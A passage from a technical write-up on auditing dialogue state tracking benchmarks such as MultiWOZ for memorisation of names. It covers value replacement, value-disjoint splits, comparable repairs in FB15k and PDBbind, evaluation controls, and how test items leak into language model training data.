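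The same tracker loses about 12 points on one test and 30 on the other. The 95% and 80% are hypothetical, but the example shows that falls of 11.8 and 29 points could come from trackers that handle new names equally well.

The papers also differ in how they score trackers and which values they replace. Li and colleagues cleaned every tracker's output with SimpleTOD's evaluation script before scoring, which gave TripPy 61.3% on the original test set. With TripPy's own cleaning, they got 55.0%. Li and colleagues changed party sizes and dates, while Qian and colleagues replaced mainly names and places.

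Huang and colleagues replaced a set percentage of the values in each conversation, throughout its text and labels, and had people check the output. TRADE's accuracy fell steadily, from 49.1% with no replacements to 45.9% at 10%, 26.0% at 50% and 15.5% at 100%. Two related trackers fell at almost the same rate. So a test can produce a larger fall than Qian and colleagues found even when most of its values are familiar.

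The drop in score is consistent with a tracker that has learned which values are common and which occur together, because random replacement breaks both patterns. TRADE's accuracy at deciding whether a slot needed a value fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%, while its accuracy at producing the value fell from 89.5% to 56.8%. But random replacement can also produce conversations that make little sense, which could lower the score too, and we can't separate the two causes from the drop alone.

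### Models from 2025 and 2026

All the trackers above are small models from 2019 to 2022, fine-tuned on MultiWOZ. A non-exhaustive search found no examples of the same before-and-after test on a language model from 2025 or 2026. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on altered MultiWOZ conversations, but it added a second user and did not introduce unseen names.

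In the closest recent work, Dokme and Heck studied eight open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. They replaced the mention of one value with its counterpart from a matched conversation containing a different value. The swap raised the share of cases in which the models produced the second value from 8.5%–12.3% to 57.5%–67.0%, so the models use the value in the conversation much of the time. However, the experiment doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar hotel, because both values came from conversations based on MultiWOZ.

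In another experiment, Dokme and Heck prevented the models from using the first mention of the user's value. The share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. The remaining correct answers might come from later mentions of the value or from guessing a common value. Rerunning the experiment with unfamiliar names would help distinguish these explanations, because a model can still copy a new name from a second mention but is very unlikely to guess it.

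## Splitting the data so that training and test share no values

An auditor can create a value-disjoint split by dividing the original conversations again so that the hotels and stations in the test set never appear in the training set. This keeps the conversations as people wrote them, which avoids the inconsistencies that replacing values can create, such as a clerk describing a Best Western as a guesthouse. The rule normally applies only to open slots. Even then, a clean division may be impossible because popular names appear throughout the data.

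### Why a perfect split may not exist

We can draw the conversations as a graph, where each point is a conversation and a line joins any two that share an open value. Those two must go into the same part, because otherwise their shared value would occur in both parts. A perfect split therefore exists only if the graph has separate pieces with no lines between them.

Here are six made-up conversations:

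| Conversation | Open values |
|---|---|
| 1 | cambridge, gonville hotel |
| 2 | gonville hotel, oak bistro |
| 3 | oak bistro, cambridge |
| 4 | cambridge, bridge guest house |
| 5 | bridge guest house, caffe uno |
| 6 | caffe uno, ely |

Conversations 1 and 6 have no value in common, but a chain of shared values connects them. Conversation 1 shares "cambridge" with 4, which shares "bridge guest house" with 5, which shares "caffe uno" with 6. Conversations 2 and 3 each share a value with 1, so all six are connected, and any split between training and test would leave at least one value in both.

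The auditor can drop conversation 4, leaving 1, 2 and 3 for training and 5 and 6 for testing, with no shared values. Or the auditor can keep all six conversations, put 4 in the test set and accept that "cambridge" occurs in both sets. "Cambridge" would then be one of the test set's four distinct values and one of its six mentions.

In MultiWOZ the loss would be much larger than one conversation. Qian and colleagues found that "cambridge" is the destination in about half of the conversations about trains, and Huang and colleagues found that it accounts for 46.8% of train departures in the test set. No trip starts and ends in the same city, so if both figures hold throughout the data, about 97% of train trips involve Cambridge. Nearly all conversations about trains would therefore have to go into one part of the split, leaving almost none in the other.

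Comparing triplets instead of bare values would make a split possible. Trips to Cambridge could go into the training set and trips from Cambridge into the test set, with almost no station triplets in common. But most of the station names in the test set would already have appeared in the opposite slot during training, so this would be a poor test of new names.

Conversations about several domains add more links, because two tourists in different hotels may eat at the same restaurant. Finding the fewest conversations to drop while keeping both parts large enough is computationally hard in general. A common shortcut is to choose some values for the test and delete the training items that contain them.

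### Removing food types from DSTC2

DSTC2 contains spoken conversations between people and an automatic restaurant-finding system, and every value in its original test set also occurs in training. To reduce this overlap, Xu and Hu picked 26 of the 74 food types at random and deleted all training instances in which one of these was the correct answer.

| | Original | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
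| Food types in training | 74 | 48 |
| Training instances | 11,677 | 8,546 |
| Test instances | 9,890 | 9,890 |
| Food types in the test set that are unseen | 0% | 30.4% |

The 30.4% could refer to distinct food types or to mentions. The removal reduced the training data by 27% and left the test set unchanged, with both familiar and unseen foods.

Xu and Hu's copying tracker got only 11.6% of the unseen food types right, although it can in principle copy any word. They attributed this to the tracker's tendency to memorise common food words. Speech recognition errors can't be the main reason, because apart from special entries such as "dontcare", only 9.7% of the food labels in the test set are missing from the recognised text.

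To counter this, they hid some of the values during training by replacing the numbers that represent the correct food word with zeros in a random share of cases, so the tracker had to identify the food from context. Hiding 5% of the values raised accuracy on unseen foods to 34.4% and left accuracy on familiar foods roughly the same. This is better evidence of memorisation than the low score alone, because both runs used the same training and test conversations. But about two thirds of the answers on unseen foods were still wrong, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

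One possible cause is the deletion rule, which deletes a turn only when its correct answer is a removed food. If a user asks for a removed food, finds that no restaurant serves it and settles for Italian, the later turns stay in the training data. The dialogue history for those turns still contains the removed food, but always as a wrong answer, so a tracker could learn to ignore it. Deleting whole conversations would prevent this. Xu and Hu also report only one random choice of 26 foods, and another choice might give a different score.

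Balaraman and Magnini repeated the removal with a tracker that did about as well on unseen foods as on familiar ones, but its task was easier because it chose from a list that included the removed foods.

They also trained the tracker on DSTC2 and tested it on DSTC3, a later set of conversations with a tourist-information system. Of the 112 values for area, food and price in DSTC3, 27 don't occur in DSTC2, so they could test it on unseen values without deleting any data. The tracker scored 77.9% on unseen foods, compared with 84.0% on all foods, and 68.5% on unseen areas, compared with 78.0% on all areas.

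### New names from a simulator

A program that generates conversations can make the split perfect from the start. Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016), in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, did this for the bAbI dialogue tasks, a set of simulated restaurant bookings. They divided 10 types of cuisine and 10 locations in half and built two databases, each with

5 cuisines × 5 locations × 3 price ranges × 8 ratings = 600 restaurants

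The training conversations and the ordinary test set use one database, and an additional test set uses only a second one. The two databases share price ranges, ratings and party sizes, but no restaurants, cuisines, locations, phone numbers or addresses.

The undivided lists would allow 2,400 restaurants, so this design leaves out half of the possible combinations. If French food is in one half and Tokyo in the other, there are no French restaurants in Tokyo, because such a restaurant would link the two halves, as conversation 4 does in the example above. With real data, the auditor would have to throw away such conversations after somebody had paid for them, whereas a simulator doesn't generate them.

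The simulator writes the user's lines for both test sets from the same 43 sentence patterns, so the names are the main difference between them. Xu and Hu converted the bookings into a tracking test and measured accuracy on two slots:

| | Ordinary test | New names | New names, after hiding 10% of values in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 100% | 86.2% | 100% |
| Location | 100% | 74.7% | 99.6% |

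Hiding values closes the gap almost completely, so the model's errors on new names here apparently came from relying on familiar ones. The method probably works so well because a few fixed phrases always surround the name. Real users phrase requests in many more ways, which may be why it helped less on DSTC2.

In the original version of the task, a system picks its next line from a list of candidates that already includes lines with the new names. Xu and Hu consider this unrealistic because the system never has to produce an unknown name itself.

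### Dividing MultiWOZ again

Yang and colleagues re-split their small selection of MultiWOZ 2.1 conversations. They ranked the entities in the clerks' replies by frequency, assigned the common ones to the training set and the rest to the test set, and placed each conversation according to the entity in its reply. By their measure, entity overlap between the two sets fell from 78% to 30%. It presumably stayed above zero because some conversations mention entities from both groups.

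They accepted this overlap and did not drop any conversations:

| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 1,839 | 117 | 141 | 2,097 |
| New split | 1,472 | 252 | 373 | 2,097 |

The total is only about a fifth of MultiWOZ, but the selection was already that small before the re-split. The re-split shrank the training set by 20%.

Yang and colleagues then retrained four systems that write the clerk's replies and scored them by entity F1, which is high if the replies name the right entities and few wrong ones.

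| System | Standard split | New split | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLMP | 32.4% | 23.9% | 8.5 |
| GraphDialog | 34.1% | 25.4% | 8.7 |
| DF-Net | 35.1% | 26.5% | 8.6 |
| Yang and colleagues' own system | 37.2% | 32.8% | 4.4 |

The order of the systems doesn't change. The drops in score don't measure how much overlap had inflated the old scores, because the systems also had less training data and were tested on different conversations. The ranking step also put the rarer entities into the test set, and those may be harder for other reasons. Xu and Hu avoid that bias by choosing foods at random.

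The same paper includes a second dataset, SMD, of conversations about navigation, weather and schedules. Its overlap was already low, and the re-split reduced it from 15.3% to 2%. The three older systems still lost about 5.4 points, although one would expect a much smaller fall than on MultiWOZ if overlap were the only cause. This suggests that the smaller training set or the rarer entities matter as well.

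### Keeping whole services for the test

The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, from which Qian and colleagues took their replacement names, separates its data by service, meaning one provider's booking or search system. According to *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), its creators wanted to study assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which must support many services and keep adding new ones. The dataset has 45 services in 20 domains, and *Domain-Aware Dialogue State Tracker for Multi-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2020) notes that two services in one domain can define their slots differently.

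Each service has a schema that describes its slots in plain language and lists the permitted values of closed slots. A tracker can read the schema of a service it has never trained on. *Enhancing Performance on Seen and Unseen Dialogue Scenarios* (2023) reports that 11 of the 21 services in the test set are new, and that 77% of the turns involve at least one new service. In MultiWOZ, all domains and slots in the test set also occur in the training set.

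This design tests more than handling new names, because the tracker also has to interpret unfamiliar slots. However, it doesn't ensure that the names are new. *SGD-QA* (2021) points out that seen and unseen services can have similar slots and functions, so a new restaurant service could well cover the same cities as an old one. To measure how well a tracker handles new names, an auditor would still have to count the shared values and score the unseen ones separately.

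### Reversed facts in FB15k

Researchers in other fields have made similar repairs, and their experience shows that the choice of what to separate matters a great deal. FB15k is a knowledge-graph benchmark in which a model fills in the missing entity (a person, place or thing) in a fact such as (Barack Obama, nationality, United States). Toutanova and Chen found in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015) that 80.9% of the test facts linked two entities that were also linked by a training fact.

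Often one fact was the other in reverse. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) gives an example from a related benchmark, WN18, where the test fact (feline, hyponym, cat) follows from the training fact (cat, hypernym, feline).

Toutanova and Chen repaired FB15k in three steps:

1. Keep the 401 most frequent relations.
2. Compare the entity pairs of every two relations. If at least 97% are the same, either as they stand or in reverse, keep only one of the relations.
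3. Remove every validation and test fact whose two entities have a direct link in training.

The result became known as FB15k-237, after its 237 relations. The scores in the table are mean reciprocal ranks, in which a right answer earns 100 if ranked first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on.

| | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 1,345 | 237 |
| Entities | 14,951 | 14,541 |
| Training facts | 483,142 | 272,115 |
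| Test facts | 59,071 | 20,466 |
| Test facts with a direct link in training | 80.9% | 0% |
| Score of a model that only checks direct links | 79.1 | 6.3 |
| Score of a model that learns a numerical representation of each entity | 65.9 | 26.6 |

The repair removed 65% of the test facts but hardly any entities. Keeping the entities makes sense because a model can't predict the nationality of a person who never appears in training. By contrast, *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) reports that the test set of WN18RR, a repaired version of WN18, has 212 entities that are missing from training, so about 6.7% of the test facts are impossible to predict in any reasonable way. Dialogue state tracking doesn't have this problem as long as the conversation contains the new name.

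The repair also changed which model scored higher. In *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) compared an early model, TransE, with a later one, ComplEx. On the original FB15k, ComplEx ranked the right answer in its top ten for 83.2% of the questions, and TransE did so for 62.4%. On the repaired version, FB15k-237, TransE was ahead, with 47.5% against 42.3%.

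Akrami and colleagues do not think the old benchmark can be defended by pointing out that real knowledge graphs also contain reversed facts. Freebase, the source of FB15k, added each such fact together with its reverse, so nobody would ever have one and need to predict the other.

### Close matches in PDBbind

PDBbind is a collection of protein structures, each with a small molecule bound to it and a measurement of how strongly it binds. Models are usually trained on PDBbind and tested on a related benchmark, CASF. Graber and colleagues found close training matches for about half of the test cases, then filtered the training data and left the test sets unchanged. They called the result PDBbind CleanSplit.

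They removed a training case if its protein, its molecule, the position of the molecule and the binding strength were all similar to those of a test case. They also removed cases with nearly the same molecule and a similar binding strength, whatever the protein. Together these rules excluded 711 of 18,623 training cases.

Next they removed near-copies from the training data, using a graph like the one for conversations. They linked cases that were very similar, deleted the case with the most links, and repeated this until no links remained. This removed another 1,451 cases.

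Pafnucy, a model published in 2018, had a prediction error of 1.046 after training on the full data and 1.484 after training on CleanSplit. The scale is logarithmic, so the typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to about 30. The performance of GenScore, a newer model, dropped much less.

A smaller training set could also raise the error, but Graber and colleagues report a check on this for their own model, GEMS. Of the 285 cases in the main test set, 144 had no close match in the original training data. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on the full data and 1.367 when trained on CleanSplit. So the loss of data doesn't seem to have hurt GEMS on new cases, and thinning out the near-copies may have helped. They don't report the same check for Pafnucy.

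The filter could make the test too hard. It keeps most training cases that resemble a test case but bind much more strongly or weakly than the test case does, because these can teach a model which small differences matter. A model that looks up similar cases will mainly find ones with a misleading answer, so it may score worse than it would on entirely new proteins.

Every model has to be retrained on the new split, so old scores are of little use. Graber and colleagues could retrain only two published models, because the others lacked training code, instructions or public data. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) says that graphDelta, a method from 2020, came second on CleanSplit. This is probably a misreading, because graphDelta was not one of the two retrained models.

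*Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) re-splits the whole database instead of filtering only the training set. Models trained on the old split did better on the new test set than retrained models because their training data included some of the new test cases or close relatives of them. *HonestAffinity* (2026), which uses the new split as its main test, puts the drop in correlation at 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models.

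### When to re-split and when to replace values

The choice depends mostly on whether the auditor can retrain the model and whether an edited item would still have a correct label.

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor can't retrain the model | Replace values | A new division doesn't change what the model has already trained on |
| One value links most of the data, like "cambridge" | Replace values | A split would discard too many conversations or leave too much overlap |
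| There are many values, each in only a few items | Re-split | Few items are lost and the text stays natural |
| A new value would change the right answer in an unknown way | Re-split | Nobody knows how strongly a substituted molecule binds without measuring it |
| The test set has to stay comparable with earlier work | Filter only the training data | The test items stay the same, though every model needs retraining |

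The new training set differs from the old one in size and content as well as in its overlap with the test set, so a change in score after retraining may not be due to overlap alone. Training a second model on a random sample of the original data, equal in size to the new training set and with the shared values left in, would help separate these effects. Value substitution doesn't need this control because it evaluates the same trained model on both test sets.

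For MultiWOZ, it may work best to combine splitting the conversations with replacing some values. In the six-conversation example, changing "cambridge" to "norwich" throughout conversation 4 would allow training on 1, 2 and 3 and testing on 4, 5 and 6, with no shared values and no conversations discarded. On the full dataset, an auditor could split the conversations by hotel, restaurant and attraction as far as the links between them allow, then replace the station names in the test part.

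## Telling memorisation apart from a harder test

The 29-point fall that Qian and colleagues found with new names measures inflation only if the new test is as hard as the old one in every other way. In the earlier example, the tracker read 80% of destinations correctly and filled in half of the rest from memory, so its accuracy was 90%. If it reads new names as well as the old ones, its accuracy falls to 80%, and all 10 points are inflation. If the new names are also harder to read and it gets only 70% of them right, its accuracy falls by 20 points, and only half of that is inflation.

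### One wrong name can fail many turns

As shown earlier, joint goal accuracy magnifies a modest loss on individual names. An auditor can also work backwards, from the fall in the score to the accuracy on names. Suppose a tracker's errors are independent and it gets a familiar name right with probability p and a new one with probability q. If a state contains m new names, its chance of being entirely correct changes by a factor of

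(q / p)^m

The BART tracker kept 27.0/56.0, or 48%, of its original score. The table shows what this would imply if every state had the same number of new names:

| New names in each state | q / p | Accuracy on new names if p is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 46% |
| 2 | 69% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |

With three new names per state, the tracker would still get about three quarters of the names right. These figures are only a guide, because real states vary in how many names they contain. But a drop of half in the score doesn't mean that half of the answers came from memory.

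Errors also carry over to later turns. MultiWOZ's test conversations have about seven user turns on average. If a tracker misses one hotel name in the first of seven turns and gets everything else right, it scores zero out of seven. If the user gives the name in the fifth turn, the same mistake leaves four correct turns, or 57%. A test that puts difficult names early will therefore produce a larger fall in score than one that puts them late.

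*Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) examined the tracker SOM-DST on MultiWOZ 2.1. The final state was wrong in 642 of 999 test conversations, and the first error in these conversations mostly came near the beginning.

One remedy is to separate new errors from those carried over from earlier turns. *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) proposes flexible goal accuracy, which gives a turn partial credit if all its errors are carried over. The amount of credit is adjustable. At one extreme the score equals joint goal accuracy, and at the other it measures only whether the tracker handled the latest turn correctly. *Granular Change Accuracy* (2024) points out that one new error still cancels everything else the tracker got right in that turn.

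Reporting accuracy on each replaced slot is simpler for an audit of names. Heck and colleagues did this for TripPy on their test set with mostly invented values. In the slots with at least one unseen value, 90% of the values were unseen on average. Accuracy stayed high in most of these slots, and the losses were mainly in the train domain. Yet they later reported a joint goal accuracy for the same set that was 15 points below the original. A reader who saw only the joint score might think TripPy had trouble with new names of every kind.

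### Longer names, odder names and mixed-up types

Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021) report in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* that the original names in MultiWOZ are places in the UK, while the replacements that Qian and colleagues used are all in the US. In one example from the paper, "warkworth house" becomes "clarion inn & suites atlanta downtown", which takes the name from two words to six, counting "&". If a generating tracker got each word right 97% of the time, it would get the two-word name right 94% of the time and the six-word name 83% of the time, an 11-point drop even if it had memorised nothing.

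The new name also includes a city, Atlanta, which a tracker might label as a destination. A model trained on web text may assign Atlanta a low probability in a conversation about Cambridge. No one seems to have measured either effect. Using British guesthouses with names of similar length would avoid both.

TripPy copies a marked stretch of text, so length should matter less to it, yet it lost nearly as many points on this test set as the BART tracker. The mixed-up types of name are a more likely cause of its losses. TripPy scored 11 points higher on the set from Heck and colleagues, even though that set replaces more of the values. A good part of the larger fall on this test set therefore probably comes from the choice of replacements rather than from their being new.

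A clash with the database is a less likely explanation here, because the BART tracker and TripPy don't query it when they predict the dialogue state. Contradictions inside the conversation can still cause errors, such as when the clerk calls a Best Western a guesthouse.

### How much labels can move a score

Ye and colleagues show how sensitive joint goal accuracy is to labels. They changed only 2.1% of the slot labels in the validation and test sets and left the training labels alone. These are four of the eight trackers they tested:

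| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy, old labels | Corrected labels | Slot accuracy, old labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56.36% | 73.62% | 97.59% | 98.85% |
| SOM-DST | 51.24% | 66.78% | 97.15% | 98.38% |
| TripPy | 55.18% | 64.75% | 97.48% | 98.33% |
| SimpleTOD | 51.75% | 57.18% | 96.78% | 96.97% |

STAR's joint goal accuracy rose 17 points when its slot accuracy rose by little more than one point. A replacement program that breaks a small share of the labels could therefore cause a large fall in joint goal accuracy.

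Qian and colleagues saw a similar effect from their own repairs, which mainly added missing labels for things the clerk had mentioned. The BART tracker's score rose from 56.0% to 67.4%, SimpleTOD's from 53.6% to 62.1% and TRADE's from 45.6% to 55.2%. They repaired the training labels too, so the gains come from both fairer marking and better training. Still, BART gained 11 points with the hotels and stations unchanged, which is more than a third the size of the fall they attribute to new names.

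The test set with replaced names has at least one faulty label, "saint johns college", which nobody in the conversation mentions. The BART tracker also got the guesthouse wrong on that turn, but the faulty label would have made the turn count as wrong anyway.

A faulty label contributes to the fall in score only if the replacement created the fault. A label that no tracker could match before the replacement cannot lower the score further afterwards. Some such faults already existed, since values that nobody mentioned were one of the two most common types of error that Ye and colleagues found in version 2.1. To look for new faults, an auditor could search both versions for labels whose value occurs in the old conversation but not in the new one.

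Broken labels are unlikely to explain most of the 29 points, because the replacement would have had to break the labels of about half the turns that the tracker originally got right. Huang, Halbe and colleagues also ran a tracker on the replaced names, and it scored 56.1% after extra training. If they used the same test set, a tracker can match the labels of at least 56.1% of the turns.

#### A fall of 6 points on the same names

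Before the extra training, Huang, Halbe and colleagues found a much smaller fall of 6.4 points. Their version of SimpleTOD, built on BART, scored 54.8% on the MultiWOZ 2.2 test set and 48.4% with the replaced names. Qian and colleagues had also fine-tuned BART, and the two papers share three authors, so one would expect similar results.

Neither paper explains the difference. Huang, Halbe and colleagues describe the earlier finding as a fall of more than 8% for SimpleTOD, but the published result is the 29-point fall for the BART tracker. The two groups may have used different versions of the labels or of the replaced set. Heck and colleagues' two trackers scored just under 30%, which supports the lower result. Until someone reruns both trackers on one fixed version, the 29-point fall is better treated as a single measurement than as an established effect of new names on BART.

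### CheckDST and its paired score

CheckDST, a set of tests by Cho and colleagues, scrambles the letters of names, so that "cambridge" might become "mbadgceir". Names from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which Qian and colleagues used, would not have been new to some of the trackers Cho and colleagues tested, because those trackers had already been trained on that dataset.

The tests count a turn only if the tracker gets both versions right. Let f(z) be 1 if the predicted state for turn z is entirely correct and 0 otherwise, and let z̃ be the same turn after the change. Over n turns,

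paired score = (1/n) Σ 1[f(zᵢ) = 1 and f(z̃ᵢ) = 1]

A paired score counts a turn only if the tracker gets it right on both tests, so it catches inconsistency that a comparison of two averages misses. Suppose a tracker gets 60 of 100 turns right on the original test and 60 on the changed one, but only 45 turns are right both times. The averages are equal, but the paired score is 45%, because the tracker got 15 turns right only on the original test and another 15 only on the changed one.

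The results for MultiWOZ 2.3 are medians over five training runs:

| Tracker | How it fills slots | Original test | Right with both real and scrambled names | Output names found in the scrambled conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | Copies | 62.3% | 16.5% | 100% |
| ConvBERT-DG | Copies | 62.0% | 16.2% | 100% |
| BART | Generates | 52.5% | 9.8% | 75.4% |
| SOLOIST | Generates | 54.8% | 10.7% | 81.1% |
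| MUPPET | Generates | 54.9% | 7.8% | 68.4% |

A paired score doesn't give the accuracy on scrambled names alone. For TripPy, that accuracy could be anywhere between 16.5% and 54.2%, because the tracker might have got scrambled turns right even where it got the originals wrong. This probably happens rarely, so the true figure is likely near the lower end.

The last column is the most relevant to memorisation. The copying trackers never output a name that was missing from the conversation, so they can't have answered with a remembered hotel. Yet only about 26% of the turns they got right with real names were also right with scrambled ones. Their usual mistake was leaving the slot empty. Memorised output therefore can't explain the whole fall, at least for this type of tracker.

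Memorisation can't explain all the errors made by trackers that generate values, either. Cho and colleagues inspected 100 failures for each tracker, choosing cases the tracker had got right at an earlier stage of training. For the trackers that generate values, about 60% of these failures were empty predictions and 40% were wrong values. Some of the wrong values were miscopied rather than memorised, such as "osjkal" for "osdi jkal".

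An empty slot can still result from memorisation in a broader sense, if the tracker has learned to respond only to names it saw in training. Or the tracker may fail to recognise "osdi jkal" as a restaurant because the name is so odd. Comparing stages of training helps separate these explanations because the test, including its scrambled names, stays the same. After the first few passes through the training data, scores on the original test kept rising, while most of the paired scores levelled off or fell. The oddness of the names can't explain why trackers began to fail on turns they had previously got right.

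### Changing the wording but not the names

A paraphrase control keeps the slots and values and changes only the wording. If scores stay the same, the trackers can handle new wording by itself. Li and colleagues ran this control by translating user lines into German and back, discarding any translation that had lost a required value. The trackers' scores fell by at most two points.

This control covers only mild rewording. Cho and colleagues used paraphrases that replaced 74% of the words. The copying trackers were right on both versions of about 36% of turns, and the generating trackers on 43% to 45%. These paired scores are usually lower than ordinary accuracy because a tracker must get both versions right. If TripPy scored 62.3% on each version and its errors were unrelated, its paired score would be 39% (0.623²) even though paraphrasing had not reduced its accuracy. However, Cho and colleagues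 cite two other studies that found substantial falls in accuracy with heavier paraphrasing.

A change in wording explains little, if any, of the drop in scores that Qian and colleagues found, because replacing names doesn't change the rest of each sentence. Wording matters more for CoCo, which uses a language model to write the user's line from scratch.

### Asking people to check the new conversations

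Human checks can rule out wrong labels and unnatural text as causes of a lower score. In CoCo, judges found fewer wrong labels on the new user lines than on the originals, so bad labels on those lines can't explain the drop in scores. Switching off the classifier that screens out faulty lines lowered the trackers' scores by only about one more point, which also suggests that a few bad lines make little difference.

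The judges checked only what the user added in the latest turn. Joint goal accuracy uses the whole accumulated state, so a labelling error from earlier in the conversation can still make a turn count as wrong. But such errors would affect the original test in the same way, so they would add little to the fall in accuracy.

Qian and colleagues checked their label repairs by hand in 200 conversations. They report no such check for the set with replaced names. One would have helped show how many labels became wrong when the names were replaced.

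### Retraining on other new values

Another control adds new values to the training data that differ from those in the test. If the score recovers, the test conversations must be readable and most of their labels must be correct. TripPy rose from 35.5% to 56.2% on CoCo's hardest test, recovering 80% of what it had lost, so impossible turns can account for only a small part of the original fall.

Recovery doesn't prove that memorisation caused the fall, because more varied training data can also improve a tracker in general. When Li and colleagues added eight times the original amount of training data in generated examples, TripPy's score on the ordinary test rose from 55.0% to 60.5%. The gap between scores on familiar and new names is therefore more informative than the new score alone.

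Huang, Halbe and colleagues report both scores. They added copies of the training conversations with scrambled names, first alone and then with a penalty whenever the model found one version of a conversation harder than the other:

| Training | Original names | Replaced names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.8% | 48.4% | 6.4 |
| With scrambled copies | 59.2% | 53.1% | 6.0 |
| With scrambled copies and the penalty | 60.0% | 56.1% | 3.9 |

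The scrambled copies raised both scores by more than four points and left the gap almost unchanged, so they seem to have improved tracking generally. The penalty narrowed the gap to 3.9 points, which could be memorisation that the training didn't remove or the extra difficulty of long American names.

Song, Zang and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism in Dialogue State Tracking*, found a much clearer effect on a simple copying tracker. They made 32 copies of the training examples that contained a value and replaced about half of the values with random strings. They scored the tracker by F1, which is high if it finds most of the values and adds few wrong ones. On unseen random strings, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.88, while on the original MultiWOZ values it went from 0.91 to 0.90. The tracker got no better on the original test, so general improvement can't explain the gain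 on random strings. But it may partly have learned what random strings look like.

### Swapping in names the tracker already knows

The most direct control for unfamiliarity replaces each name in the test with a different name from the training data. For example, "bridge guest house" might become "gonville hotel" throughout a conversation. The auditor uses the same program, slots and conversations as when inserting new names, so both versions contain the same broken labels and contradictions.

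Suppose a tracker scores 56% on the original test, 45% with familiar replacements and 27% with new ones. The 18-point gap between the last two scores comes from the names being new, provided that the two lists match in length and type. The other 11 points are harder to interpret because they include both damage from the replacement itself and the loss of remembered associations, such as which hotel goes with which area or which town follows a particular phrase. Memory would therefore have added between 18 and 29 points to the original score.

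Song and colleagues came close to this control by changing the training data as well as the test. They replaced the values in both with the same set of random ten-character strings, and then tried every combination of training and test data. The F1 scores for MultiWOZ were:

| Training data | Test with original values | Test with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Random strings | 0.36 | 0.88 |

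The random strings are about as easy as real names for a tracker that has trained on them (F1 of 0.88 against 0.91), so their oddness has very little effect. A tracker that hasn't trained on them has an F1 of 0.44 on the same test. New ordinary names are just as difficult, with an F1 of 0.36. Nearly all of the drop in this tracker's F1 comes from unfamiliarity.

The size of the effect may not carry over to trackers built on pre-trained models. Song and colleagues' tracker learned all its word representations from the training data, so it had no information about words missing from that data. Pre-training exposes BART and GPT-2 to many names, and they can build unfamiliar ones from smaller pieces. The experiment also scored single slots in single turns, so joint goal accuracy did not magnify the effect.

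The TRADE experiment by Huang, Feng and colleagues is closer to a swap without retraining, because most of their replacement values had probably appeared in the training data. But they randomly replaced values in every kind of slot, which makes conversations less coherent than only swapping one hotel for another would. They also didn't run a matching version with unseen values.

A non-exhaustive search found no study that compares familiar and unseen replacement names in the same MultiWOZ conversations, using the same trained tracker. This comparison would take little work, since a program that can insert new names needs only a second list, taken from the training data.

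## Detecting test items in the training data of large language models

The audits described so far compare two known sets of data. A large language model trains on much of the public web, and most developers don't publish what they collected, so an auditor usually has no training set to search. Splitting a benchmark at random doesn't keep its test items out of the training data. Anyone can download MultiWOZ's training, validation and test conversations together, so a program that gathers web text can collect the test part along with the rest. Larger training collections also make accidental copies more likely, and *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of at least 10,000-fold since 2020.

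### How test items reach a model

The simplest way for test items to enter a model's training data is through a copy of the dataset. People who build MultiWOZ trackers often publish the data with their code, sometimes converted to another format, and these copies may include the labels.

Test items also spread through discussions and solutions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, mention blog posts, teaching materials and worked answers. Papers about MultiWOZ also do this when they print a conversation with its correct labels to explain an error.

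Test items can also enter a model's training data through fine-tuning. After pre-training on web text, developers train the model further on smaller collections of instructions, questions and answers. Spiesberger and colleagues examined Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. In the data for the last stage of fine-tuning, they found exact copies of test items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. The data contained at least 49.5% of the puzzles, with their solutions. Olmo 3's developers had used ZebraLogic to evaluate the same model.

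Researchers can leak a test set by evaluating a chatbot on it. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, point out that pasting test items into a chatbot sends them to its developer, who may train later versions on users' conversations. OpenAI's policy allowed this for ChatGPT's web page unless the user opted out, but stopped allowing it for the paid API in March 2023. They found that 90 of 212 papers evaluating GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had used the web page, submitting about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets in total. A developer would struggle to filter these out, because researchers wrap test items in instructions and sometimes shorten or alter them.

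Finally, a model with web access can look up the answer during the test. For MultiWOZ, it could search for the user's opening line and find a labelled copy of the conversation. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, add that the answer may be in the files supplied with a test, such as a software project's history containing the later fix. Searching the training data would not reveal this kind of exposure, because it happens during a particular run of the test. Whoever runs the test has to block web access or read the record of what the model looked up.

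Angulo and colleagues classify the routes of contamination by what would block them. Keeping a test set private keeps copies of its items, including reworded ones, out of the training data, but it doesn't keep out the source material for those items. Many of MultiWOZ's hotels and restaurants are real businesses with websites and reviews, so a model could learn which part of town a guesthouse is in without training on a MultiWOZ conversation.

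Developers seldom tell readers enough to judge these risks. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents. About half were releases from seven organisations, and the rest were evaluation papers. No document addressed every type of contamination in the audit's scheme. The coders often disagreed about individual entries, so the audit's more detailed rates are less reliable.

### Matching word sequences

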